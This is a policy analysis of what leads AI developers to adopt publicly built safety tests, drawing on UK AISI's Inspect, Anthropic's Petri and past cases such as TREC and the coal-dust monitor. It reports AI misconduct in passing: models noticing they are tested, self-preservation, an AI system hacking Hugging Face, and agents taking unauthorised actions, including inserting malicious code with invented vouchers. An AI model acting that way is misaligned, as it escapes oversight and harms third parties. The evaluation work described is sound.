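A government agency can start a tool and later leave most of the work to others. NSA's *Security-Enhanced Linux* page has not been updated since 2008 and links to the community's site, though the agency still helps maintain the software. The agency's smaller role did no harm because companies were paying people to maintain it. Paul Moore, who maintains SELinux in the kernel, has worked on Linux security at Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat, Cisco and Microsoft, according to the Linux Security Summit (2016). If one employer had lost interest, he could have continued the work at another.

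Companies pay to maintain free software because it helps them sell something. Red Hat sells support for Linux, and its customers include defence agencies that care about security. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system Buttercup came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, invited enquiries from anyone with code to protect. A company can offer the support that a free download lacks, but it will put its paying customers' needs first, and it may drop the tool when they lose interest.

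A foundation gives competing companies a neutral place to work together. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. Georgia Tech (2026), where OSS-CRS began, expects mentoring, regular working-group meetings, more publicity and closer contact with maintainers. This support is useful, but it doesn't include a salary for whoever repairs the code. A foundation works best when several members already depend on the software and will assign their own engineers to it, as Apache's users did. If nobody depends on the tool yet, it could remain at a foundation for years with little activity.

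Apache's users all wanted a server that worked, but the people best able to maintain a safety test may work for the companies it grades. A foundation could still let those companies' engineers do most of the repairs to the framework. The questions and scoring should stay with a public body, which would have to keep paying people to update them to keep the scores meaningful.

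## Why a company would want a safety tool: savings, customers and rules

Webmasters repaired Apache because their own sites ran on it. A frontier developer's products work well without GridTest, so the company needs some other reason to install it, beyond the test being free.

### The company's decision

A company that weighs up the costs and benefits will adopt a safety tool if

B + H + G > I + D + S + U

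B is the cost of building a similar tool, which the company saves only if it would otherwise have built one. H is the expected harm the tool prevents, counting only what the company would have to pay for. G is the gain with customers and regulators, such as avoiding a fine or keeping a contract the company would otherwise lose.

On the other side, I is the cost of integration, including computing time, and D is the cost of releasing models later. S is the value of any secrets the company gives away, for example when it describes an unreleased model to the test's maintainers. U is the expected cost of an unwelcome result.

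A bad result on a safety test can cost a company more in legal liability than fixing the problem would. If a model later helps somebody cause a blackout, the victims' lawyers will ask what the developer knew. A company that never ran the test may have a better answer than one that ran it, got a bad score and released the model anyway. But once most of its competitors run the test, skipping it starts to look negligent.

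Probably no company puts numbers on all seven terms, but employees may still raise some of them as objections. An engineer may complain that a test will take a month to connect (I), and a lawyer may not want the score in writing (U).

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to run GridTest on all its new models. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them gets a bad score. Releasing that model unfixed would carry a 2 per cent chance of an attack on the electricity network that did $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is 5% × 2% × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. The company would bear a tenth of that, $1 million a year, through lawsuits and lost customers. Fixing a model with a bad score costs $10 million, or an average of $0.5 million a year.

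| Millions of dollars a year (all invented) | The company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| B: a simpler test it need not write | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| H: expected harm avoided | +1.0 | +10.0 |
| G: customers and regulators | 0 | 0 |
| I: integration | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D: delay | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| S: lost secrecy | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| U: unwelcome results | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.5 | +6.5 |

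Society would gain $6.5 million a year if the company used GridTest, but the company would lose $2.5 million, so it chooses not to. If anything, the table understates the gain to society, because some of the sales the company would lose through delay would go to its rivals.

Suppose that federal agencies buy only from developers that run GridTest, and that these sales earn the company $4 million a year in profit. G rises to 4, the company's total becomes +1.5, and it adopts the test. A law could also lead the company to adopt it. With a $20 million fine and a one in four chance of getting caught, complying saves the company an expected $5 million. If the chance is only one in ten, complying saves an expected $2 million, and the company still prefers not to test. Outsiders can't see what a developer runs on its own computers, so the chance of detection may matter more than the size of the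 fine.

A law that binds every developer also reduces D, because no rival can use the delay to get ahead. Liability could lead a company to test even if no rule required it. If courts made the company pay for half the damage instead of a tenth, H would rise to 5 and the company would want the test to protect itself.

None of this guarantees that the company will act on the result. If the model scores badly, the company compares the cost of repairing it with its own expected loss, which is $20 million (a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 billion). It would make a $10 million repair. If the repair cost $50 million, the company would do better financially to release the model as it was, even though the expected damage to everyone would be $200 million. In that case, a purchasing condition that required only the test would not make the model safer.

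### DARPA and the importance of demand

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined how often DARPA's research reached its users. DARPA had successfully completed 150 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but it had defined and recorded transitions to users so inconsistently that GAO couldn't give a reliable success rate. GAO could look closely at only a random sample of ten programmes.

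Four factors contributed to success in those ten. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme started. The other two emerged later, and Defense One's *GAO* describes them as collaboration with the organisations that would use the technology and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals. RadioMap, a DARPA programme of the time, addressed the Defense Department's stated need to use the radio spectrum more efficiently, and it had a likely user in the Marine Corps, which was helping to test the system.

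Ten programmes are too few to show how much demand matters, and all ten came from a list of technically successful programmes. Earlier figures are more favourable but incomplete. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a DARPA-funded study from 2001, called the agency's record excellent because more than 120 of its products or technologies had entered fielded systems in forty years. That is about three a year, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. GAO had also reviewed other defence programmes set up specifically to move technology into use. On average, these programmes reported success with over 70 per cent of their projects, but most stopped tracking a technology once they had handed it over.

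Most of the users in this evidence were military, so it makes adoption look easier than it would be for AI safety tools. The Defense Department pays for the research and also buys the results. The Clean Air Task Force's *Energy Innovation at DoD* (2019) called this combination of supply and demand in one organization "nearly unique" and doubted that energy policy could copy it. CAISI can't copy it, because the government doesn't train frontier models and can't order its own staff to put GridTest into a developer's training system.

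Even with that advantage, DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. It left the job to programme managers, gave them little training in it, and didn't regularly discuss it in programme reviews. GAO recommended changes to the reviews, the training and the sharing of technical data, but the Defense Department declined to make any of them. It argued, for example, that DARPA already tailored its training to each programme's needs and to its managers' short tenures.

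GAO's findings suggest that a public team should ask developers what they need before it writes a test. But a team that built only what developers asked for would tend to produce tests with a large B and a small U, which companies have the most reason to build themselves. The tests that companies don't want may be more valuable to the public, but somebody else has to create the demand for them.

### Cybersecurity tools from the laboratories

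In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security began Transition to Practice, a programme to find that demand for cybersecurity tools from national laboratories, universities and other research centres with federal funding. According to GovCIO Media's *DHS ‘Transition to Practice’ Program Expands from Cybersecurity*, the staff listened to pitches and chose eight technologies for each group. These then went through training, a check on whether there was a market, testing and pilot projects. Finally, the department introduced them to companies and investors, hoping that someone would license them or found a start-up.

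Results came slowly at first, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *DHS S&T announces new cybersecurity risk analysis tool on the commercial market* (2016) announced the programme's fifth licence in April 2016. The pace then picked up, and the department commercialised, spun off or released ten technologies in fiscal year 2017 alone, according to Nicholas (2022) in *DHS Transitioned 10 Cyber Tech Concepts to Marketplace in FY2017*. Executive Gov's *DOE-Backed National Labs License 19 Cybersecurity Tools to Private Sector* later counted 19 licensed tools, five of them from Pacific Northwest.

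If the programme took eight tools a year from the start, it would have had about 40 after five years, so perhaps half of them were licensed. That would be a good result for laboratory software. But the department had picked the most promising tools, some of which would have been licensed without help, and a licence doesn't show that anybody used the tool.

The fifth tool, PACRAT, assesses a site's risk from hackers and physical intruders at the same time. RhinoCorps, the small Albuquerque business that licensed it, already developed tools for assessing vulnerabilities, so it could presumably offer PACRAT to its existing customers. That is a large G in the inequality. A frontier developer would have no similar gain from GridTest, but a firm that audits AI developers would, since it could use GridTest in audits that developers pay for. Public teams may therefore find it easier to interest auditors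 than developers in their tests.

### The coal-dust monitor

Coal miners who breathe too much dust can develop black lung, which is incurable. American law has limited the dust in coal mines since 1969. For decades, mine operators checked compliance by having a miner wear a small pump that drew air through a filter. They then mailed the filter to a government laboratory to be weighed. The result came back days or weeks later, too late to protect anyone on that shift.

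NIOSH, the federal agency that researches workplace safety, paid an instrument company called Rupprecht & Patashnick to develop a faster way to measure dust. The new monitor has a filter on the end of a vibrating hollow tube. As dust collects on the filter, the tube vibrates more slowly, and the device converts the change into a reading that the miner can see while he works. If the reading rises, he can move or the mine operator can improve the ventilation. Mining companies and the miners' union helped test the monitor underground, and by 2006 NIOSH had shown that it was accurate enough to use in mines. Thermo Fisher, which had absorbed Rupprecht & Patashnick, then sold it commercially.

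An operator could now buy a monitor that its industry had helped to test, for more than $10,000. Some bought one to find out which jobs were dustiest. But voluntary uptake seems to have been small, which the inequality may explain. Black lung usually appears many years after the exposure, when another company or a federal trust fund may have to pay the compensation, so H was low. Operators also did not want a reading above the limit. And official samples still had to come from the old pump, so an operator with the new monitor paid for both.

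In 2014 the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American mines, issued a rule requiring underground coal mines, from February 2016, to use the monitor for miners in the dustiest jobs. Operators also had to send the data to the government within 24 hours of each sampled shift. The agency gave eighteen months' notice partly so that the manufacturer could produce enough monitors, which suggests that few mines already had them. Industry groups challenged the rule in court and lost in January 2016.

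The dust monitor had passed its tests by 2006 and was in compulsory use ten years later, mainly because of the federal rule. By mid-2016 about 99 per cent of dust samples were within the legal limit. That result can't be attributed to the monitor alone, because the rule also changed how often mines took samples and how they controlled dust, and operators collected many of the samples themselves. It will take much longer to learn whether fewer miners get black lung.

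The rule required a monitor that met a published performance standard, not a particular brand. Only one company made such a monitor at the time, so in practice the government had mandated a tool it had paid to develop. But a rival could have sold a better one without waiting for a new rule.

### Promises in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 came close to creating demand for a specific public tool, the classified test of hacking ability that national security agencies were to build. An earlier draft went further. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. The order he signed imposes no new mandatory regulation.

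The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only cybersecurity and that the government invites developers to take part but can't compel them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date.

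Under the order, the government asks for its 30 days of early access only if a model crosses the classified threshold. This gives developers an incentive to avoid a high score, which would increase D. Even a low score may bring little commercial benefit, because customers can't read a classified standard. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that may use models above the threshold early, and wants NIST to publish some. Developers might still take part to stay on good terms with the government, or because government hackers know things that their own don't.

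On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a broader agreement with Trump. The White House called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
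- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer is the most useful for public tools because it calls for monitoring during training, when outside testers usually have no access. A company can't monitor a model's ability to help with a biological weapon without a test, so the accord in effect calls for testing, though it doesn't name any test, public or private.

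The signatories agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

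The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would presumably apply. It is also unclear what the controls have to cover, because the government and the companies had not fully defined the "key areas" for monitoring, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by the American news site Semafor. This is awkward for the auditors, but it gives public teams an opportunity, because a company that must write standards in a few weeks has good reason to borrow an existing test. An auditor with several clients would also save money by using the same test for all of them.

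The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In the example with invented numbers, such a promise adds to G only if breaking it would embarrass the company in front of people whose opinion it values. The risk of embarrassment may be enough for the visible parts, such as hiring an auditor, but it is a much weaker incentive for a test that the company runs in private or could quietly skip.

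### Lawsuits

Liability may already be a stronger motive than the accord. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that a model able to act on its own could do more harm when it went wrong. OpenAI faces a class action because one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though the system acted autonomously. If courts agree, developers will have to pay for more of the harm their models do, and H will rise.

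The same incident suggests how much delay can matter to a company. Duball relays a report in The New York Times that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before the hack. Emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing lacked adequate security checks. A free public test that added another week would not have solved that problem.

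A drawback of liability is that, until courts settle which laws apply, a developer can't tell whether a test result will protect it by showing that it took care, or help plaintiffs by showing that it knew of a danger. Legislators could reduce this doubt by giving some legal protection to companies that run a recognised test and act on the result. That would both raise G and lower U, but the test would have to be good, or companies would get the protection without making their models safer.

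### The government as a customer

Federal purchasing has created demand for public tests before. American agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption generally have to buy products that have passed tests against a NIST standard, FIPS 140. Private laboratories run the tests, the manufacturers pay, and a government office checks the results. Apple, Google and Microsoft put products through these tests because they want federal customers. Certificates have often taken more than a year, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. A similar scheme for AI models would be useless if it took that long.

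Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about people's benefits or safety. This requirement falls on the agency, which tests whether the system suits its own task. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions has no reason to find out whether the model could plan an attack on a power station. Later that year the office required agencies' contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality, and to ask suppliers for documents about their models. A developer can meet these conditions without running any publicly developed safety test.

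A condition that named such a test would need to cover enough business to matter. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue has little reason to argue with its engineers over a contract worth a few million. The whole federal government is a far more attractive customer than one agency. Banks could add to the pressure by asking for the same test, and so could electricity companies, which would have a particularly good reason to ask about GridTest. Business customers would find such a request familiar, since they already ask software suppliers for independent security audits.

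### Binding law

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this group. Providers must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

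These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could therefore face a fine of up to $1.2 billion, which would outweigh all the costs in the example even if the chance of getting caught were small.

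The Act doesn't name a tool, and neither does the voluntary code of practice that most of the large developers have signed to show that they comply. The code does call for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If developers knew which tests those experts would use, they would have a strong reason to run them first. The Commission could therefore create demand for a public test by announcing that it would use that test. Similarly, NIST's face-recognition tests matter to companies partly because buyers look at the results.

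California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The plan must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards, and whether it uses outside assessors. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. In practice, it has to assess the risk but can choose which tests to use.

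The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million for each violation. In the invented example, that fine would not persuade the company to adopt GridTest even if it were certain to be caught, because adopting the test would still lose it $1.5 million a year. Publicity may influence companies more. Once a company has listed GridTest in its published plan, dropping the test without changing the plan would break the law, and changing the plan would attract attention. The law may therefore be better at keeping a tool in use than at getting a company to try it.

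New York has also legislated on frontier models. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, so a public team can't be sure that demand from state laws will last.

| Source of demand | Binding on developers? | Requires testing? | Names a public tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order and August framework | No | Only of hacking ability, and only if the developer takes part | Yes, a classified government test |
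| September 2026 accord | No | In effect, through monitoring and outside audits | No |
| Federal purchasing rules of 2025 | Only through contracts | Yes, for high-impact uses, by the agency | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, including red-teaming | No |
| California's law | Yes | Indirectly, through the developer's own published plan | No |

Most of a developer's engineers could not read the only public tool in the table. The laws that bind developers let them choose which test to use, and a company has some reason to prefer its own.

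There are good reasons not to write a particular test into law. Models improve so quickly that a test that is difficult one year may be useless the next, and a legislature could take years to replace it. Developers would also have more reason to train their models to pass it. A performance standard like the mine regulator's could avoid these problems. A rule could require any test of attacks on electricity networks to include questions that the developer has not seen, to give the model enough time and the right tools, and to produce results that an outside evaluator can reproduce. A developer could use its own test if it met these requirements, but it would have to spend money to bring that test up to the standard, while GridTest would be free and already approved.

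## Evaluations: when companies use tests built by government

Even if a regulator approved GridTest and the laboratory gave it away, a developer might take only the software that runs the test, or only the questions. It might also let the government run the test and receive only the results. Companies have treated the software, the questions and the results differently, so a developer that uses government software may never have run a government-written test.

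### How Inspect works

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, divides a test into three main parts. The dataset is a table of questions or tasks, each with a target, either the right answer or instructions for marking. The solver determines how the model gets from the question to an answer. It may just pass the question to the model, or it may give the model tools and let it work for hours. The scorer marks the result against the target.

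The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for *Inspect* demonstrates this with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one item, Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry". For Noah, who left before the move, the answer would be the bucket. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then prompts it to criticise and improve that answer. Because the model may reply with a whole paragraph, a second model acts as the scorer and judges whether the reply amounts to "pantry".

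This takes fewer than 20 lines of code. To test another company's model, a researcher changes the model's name in the command that starts the run. Inspect saves a log of each run, so anyone who doubts a score can read what the model wrote. In a GridTest log, for example, they might find that a model failed only because it ran out of time.

A model that writes and runs its own programs during a test also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can't damage anything real. AISI found important gaps in existing sandboxes. Some could run a model's Python code safely but gave the model no access to files or the internet. The institute built its own sandboxes and published them as additions to Inspect. For GridTest, the sandbox could hold a simulated power company for the model to attack.

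As with GridTest's framework, a developer has to connect Inspect to its unreleased models only once and can then easily add any other test written for Inspect.

### Inspect's first two years

The UK government released Inspect on 10 May 2024. *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (UK government, 2024) described it as the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be made available for wider use. Its creator, JJ Allaire, had earlier worked on RStudio and Quarto, free tools that many researchers use. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) argued that open code would help win sceptics' trust.

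Later that year the institute added Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, which it built with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, so they duplicated work and didn't review each other's code. The collection started with a few dozen tests. By then Inspect had more than 50 contributors, including other government institutes and some frontier developers, which he didn't name.

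By June 2026, Inspect had more than 240 contributors and the collection had more than 200 tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, the non-profit that surveyed company safety policies, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect.

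UK AISI chose these examples, so they are probably among the most satisfied users of Inspect. Apollo and METR also have more to gain from it than a developer does, because they test many companies' models and need one tool that works with all of them. A developer mostly tests its own models and already has software for that.

The same is true of the Engineering Playbook, which describes the other equipment a testing team needs. Its five parts cover writing evaluations, isolating them, connecting to model providers, giving researchers somewhere to work, and running very large models on supercomputers. A new government institute could avoid a year of mistakes by reading it, but frontier developers had to solve most of these problems to train their models.

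### Which developers use Inspect

Various websites list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as users of Inspect. The best evidence would come from the companies' own documents, but that evidence is uneven.

xAI has confirmed it directly. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a score on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from Stanford University, and credits "the open-source Inspect evaluation framework developed by the UK AISI". Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the challenges without help.

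The next two cards are less clear about whether xAI used Inspect. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a CyBench score of 53 per cent and didn't mention Inspect. It also listed Grok 4's earlier score of 43 per cent. Comparing the two would be misleading if xAI had changed its testing software, so it was probably still using Inspect. Four months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) dropped CyBench and named neither Inspect nor anything derived from it. xAI instead measured hacking ability with other tests, which it ran in Grok Build, the coding agent it sells, so the results also show what the model can do in a product that customers use. xAI may still run Inspect for something else, but the only public record of its use is in one model card.

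There doesn't seem to be comparable proof for Google DeepMind or Meta. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* contains 13 hacking challenges that Google DeepMind wrote and published. Their inclusion shows that a company's test can end up in a government's collection, which is useful to everyone else. But Google DeepMind could have written and run them without installing Inspect.

Anthropic uses Inspect indirectly, through a tool it developed itself.

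### Petri

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 to test models for bad behaviour such as deception and flattery. The person running the test writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. One model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test, and a third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it. One of the ready-made seeds in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The seed is a single paragraph, and the auditor uses it to invent the user, write the background instructions and carry on the conversation. If the model under test doesn't show the behaviour, the auditor can go back a few messages and try something else. The current version has more than 170 seeds and can score 38 kinds of behaviour, and a full run takes a few hours.

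Petri's *Core Concepts* confirms that Petri runs on top of Inspect. In Inspect's terms, Petri's seeds are the dataset, its auditor is the solver and its judge is the scorer. Users start an audit with Inspect's command, so a company can't run the public version of Petri without running Inspect.

Anthropic says Petri has been part of its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This makes Petri the clearest case of government software in regular use at a frontier developer, but its role was modest, at least at the start. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the main audit used internal tools and about 400 seeds. Anthropic used the public version, then unreleased, with different supporting software and 111 seeds, mostly to compare Claude with other companies' models.

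The internal version was also better because it had a filter, which the public version did not yet have, that rejected unrealistic messages from the auditor. The filter made the model about 25 per cent less likely to suspect a test and raised its rate of bad behaviour by about 5 per cent. The contents page of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, the next large model, again lists "External comparisons with Petri" separately within the wider audit. Nothing in these documents suggests that a score from the public version changed a release decision.

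That first comparison rated Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had tried to make the comparison fair by using auditors and judges from three companies, but a competitor could still reasonably object that Anthropic had written the test. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian now develops Petri with UK AISI's red team. Newer versions of UK AISI's *Inspect* also list Meridian as joint developer with the institute, so both tools now have a maintainer outside government and the companies whose models they test, much as Apache did.

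UK AISI had already built some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5 on a pre-release version of Petri that Anthropic shared, and it later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. So a company built a tool on government software, and the government then used that tool to test the company's models. The institute wrote its own scenarios and checked its own automated judge, which makes this arrangement less worrying.

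Anthropic's competitor xAI also used Petri, auditing Grok 4.20 with an internal tool it had built from Petri 2.0. It did so before Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian, so Anthropic's ownership evidently wasn't a serious obstacle. xAI could read the code, change it and run it privately. Neutral ownership probably matters more when someone publishes a ranking of several companies' models.

The latest version of Petri may give developers another reason to run it themselves. Models can often detect that a conversation is artificial, and may then behave unusually well. An add-on called Dish therefore tests the model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in a real product. Developers already have both, while outside testers usually have to ask for them or imitate them.

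### Why Dioptra has spread less

NIST released a new version of its own free testing platform, Dioptra, in July 2024, two months after Inspect's release. Dioptra measures how much an attack degrades an AI system. For example, a user can train an image classifier to recognise traffic signs, alter the pictures slightly and record how far the classifier's accuracy falls. No frontier developer appears to have reported using Dioptra, and none of the three xAI cards mentions it.

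Dioptra and Inspect suit different jobs. Dioptra grew out of research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, which a tester can download and run. In 2024 it needed modification to work with models available only over the internet, such as OpenAI's, while Inspect had worked with those models from the beginning. Dioptra also needs a database, a web server and several other services, whereas a researcher can install Inspect with one command.

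Inspect also had a more demanding first user than Dioptra. UK AISI needed software for its own tests of new models and wrote those tests in Inspect, so its staff ran into the faults before most outsiders did. NIST had less need to use Dioptra on frontier models. In January 2025, its AI centre improved AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, and connected the new version to Inspect.

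Dioptra may have more users than it seems, because a manufacturer that uses it to check the cameras on its production line has no reason to publish a system card. But among frontier developers, Inspect has clearly done better because it fits their models, and its popularity with outside testers has made it the obvious format for the next public test.

### Test content

Developers often report scores on tests they didn't write. xAI, for example, has used AgentHarm, which measures how often a model with access to tools carries out plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, co-wrote AgentHarm, so it is at least partly a government test. Another test, AgentDojo, comes mainly from ETH Zurich, a Swiss public university.

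| Test | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: malicious tasks the model accepts | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 2% | 33% |
| CyBench: hacking challenges solved | 43% | 53% |

Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4 on the first two tests. The set-up may explain some of the difference, because xAI tested Grok 4 with safety instructions and didn't state whether Grok 4.20 had the same ones. xAI released Grok 4.20, reported that it "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, and promised to explore further safeguards. The company included these public tests in its safety documents, but the results had no visible effect on the release.

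xAI did act on some outside tests. After Grok 4.20 matched or beat human experts on several tests of biological knowledge, the company put in filters to block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Non-profits and universities had written those tests. xAI also drew a conclusion from CyBench. It judged that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because its score was no higher than those of the best existing models. This is a weak standard, since every developer could use it to release a model as dangerous as its rivals'.

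Scores on tests like these also lose their value quickly. CyBench and AgentHarm appeared in xAI's cards of August 2025 and April 2026 but had been dropped by August 2026. A test becomes useless when the best models solve nearly all of it, or when its questions get into their training data. Inspect can outlast any single test because researchers can write harder tests for it.

### What the TREC search tests were worth

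Public test content has helped an industry before. In 1992 NIST and DARPA started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) for people who build search engines. To test whether a search engine works, a researcher has to know which documents it should have found, which means someone has to read the documents and decide. Few research groups could afford to do this for a large collection.

NIST gave every participant the same documents and the same search topics. Each team ran its own software and sent back a ranked list of results for each topic. NIST combined the top results from all the teams, and its assessors read them and marked the relevant ones. This took much less work than reading the whole collection. NIST could then score every team, and other researchers could use the marked collection for years.

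In a 2010 study for NIST, the research institute RTI International estimated that TREC had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for every dollar NIST and its partners spent. RTI surveyed search researchers and put a value on what TREC's collections, methods and meetings had saved them. The lower figure covers only the researchers who responded, while the higher one extends their answers to others in the field. On the higher estimate, about $16 million in spending had produced about $81 million in benefits, after discounting.

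The estimate depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without TREC, and those who answered the survey probably liked TREC. But it also leaves out the benefit to people who use search engines. RTI separately attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC. If that is even roughly right, the benefit to the public was far larger than the saving to researchers.

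TREC had an advantage over a safety test because its participants already wanted better search engines and could use a low score to see what to fix. They also had to agree not to use the results in advertising, which made a low score less embarrassing. A low TREC score did a company little harm, whereas a bad score on GridTest could delay a product or be cited in a lawsuit. TREC is therefore a more encouraging precedent for tests of a quality that customers want, such as resistance to hijacking, than for tests of whether a model could help with a weapon.

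### Face recognition and scores that buyers read

NIST takes almost the opposite approach to publicity in its face-recognition tests. Developers send in their software as a compiled program, which NIST can run but can't easily read. NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, including visa pictures and police mugshots, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Taking part is free, and a developer can submit an improved version every few months.

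Government agencies and other buyers read these tables before they choose a supplier, and companies near the top advertise their rank. This gives even a developer that would rather not have its errors published a reason to take part. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and in 0.2 per cent in 2018. Most of the improvement came from a new generation of neural networks, though the tests let buyers see which developers had mastered them.

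One difficulty with using this arrangement for frontier models would be that neither side wants to share its secrets with the other. CAISI is working on this problem with OpenMined. In 2019, Amazon raised a related objection, saying it had not submitted its face-recognition service because the service ran only in its cloud.

The other difficulty is that most chatbot buyers have little use for the test results. A border agency wants accurate face recognition, so it can use accuracy scores to choose a product. Most buyers of a chatbot, like the agency that wanted one for questions about pensions, have no similar use for a GridTest score. Even if they did, they couldn't learn much from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the institute's findings as industry-wide trends. Publishing results with the developers' names would put more pressure on those developers,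 but the institute needs their consent to test unreleased models and might lose some of its access.

### The government's own results

When the government runs the test itself, it can keep the questions secret and check the company's claims about its own model. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned that the science was too immature for such results to certify a model as safe.

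UK AISI received a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the model's release. It found that, 16.6 per cent of the time, the model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Anthropic published the institute's summary in its system card and called it generally consistent with its own understanding.

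This was perhaps little more than independent confirmation. The institute estimates that its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Its most thorough tests, which experts carry out by hand, can take several weeks. A developer that allows one week will get the quick version, with almost no time to investigate anything alarming in the results.

Inspect may also have contributed to another Anthropic document, the risk assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, through testing by METR. Anthropic judged that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research and noted that METR's test results supported this judgement. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, so government software probably produced some of the evidence, though Anthropic could have reached the same judgement without it.

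A government test that went wrong in 2026 led Anthropic to change its practices. UK AISI was testing models' hacking ability with internet access and without the developers' safeguards. Models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some outside tests of hacking ability.

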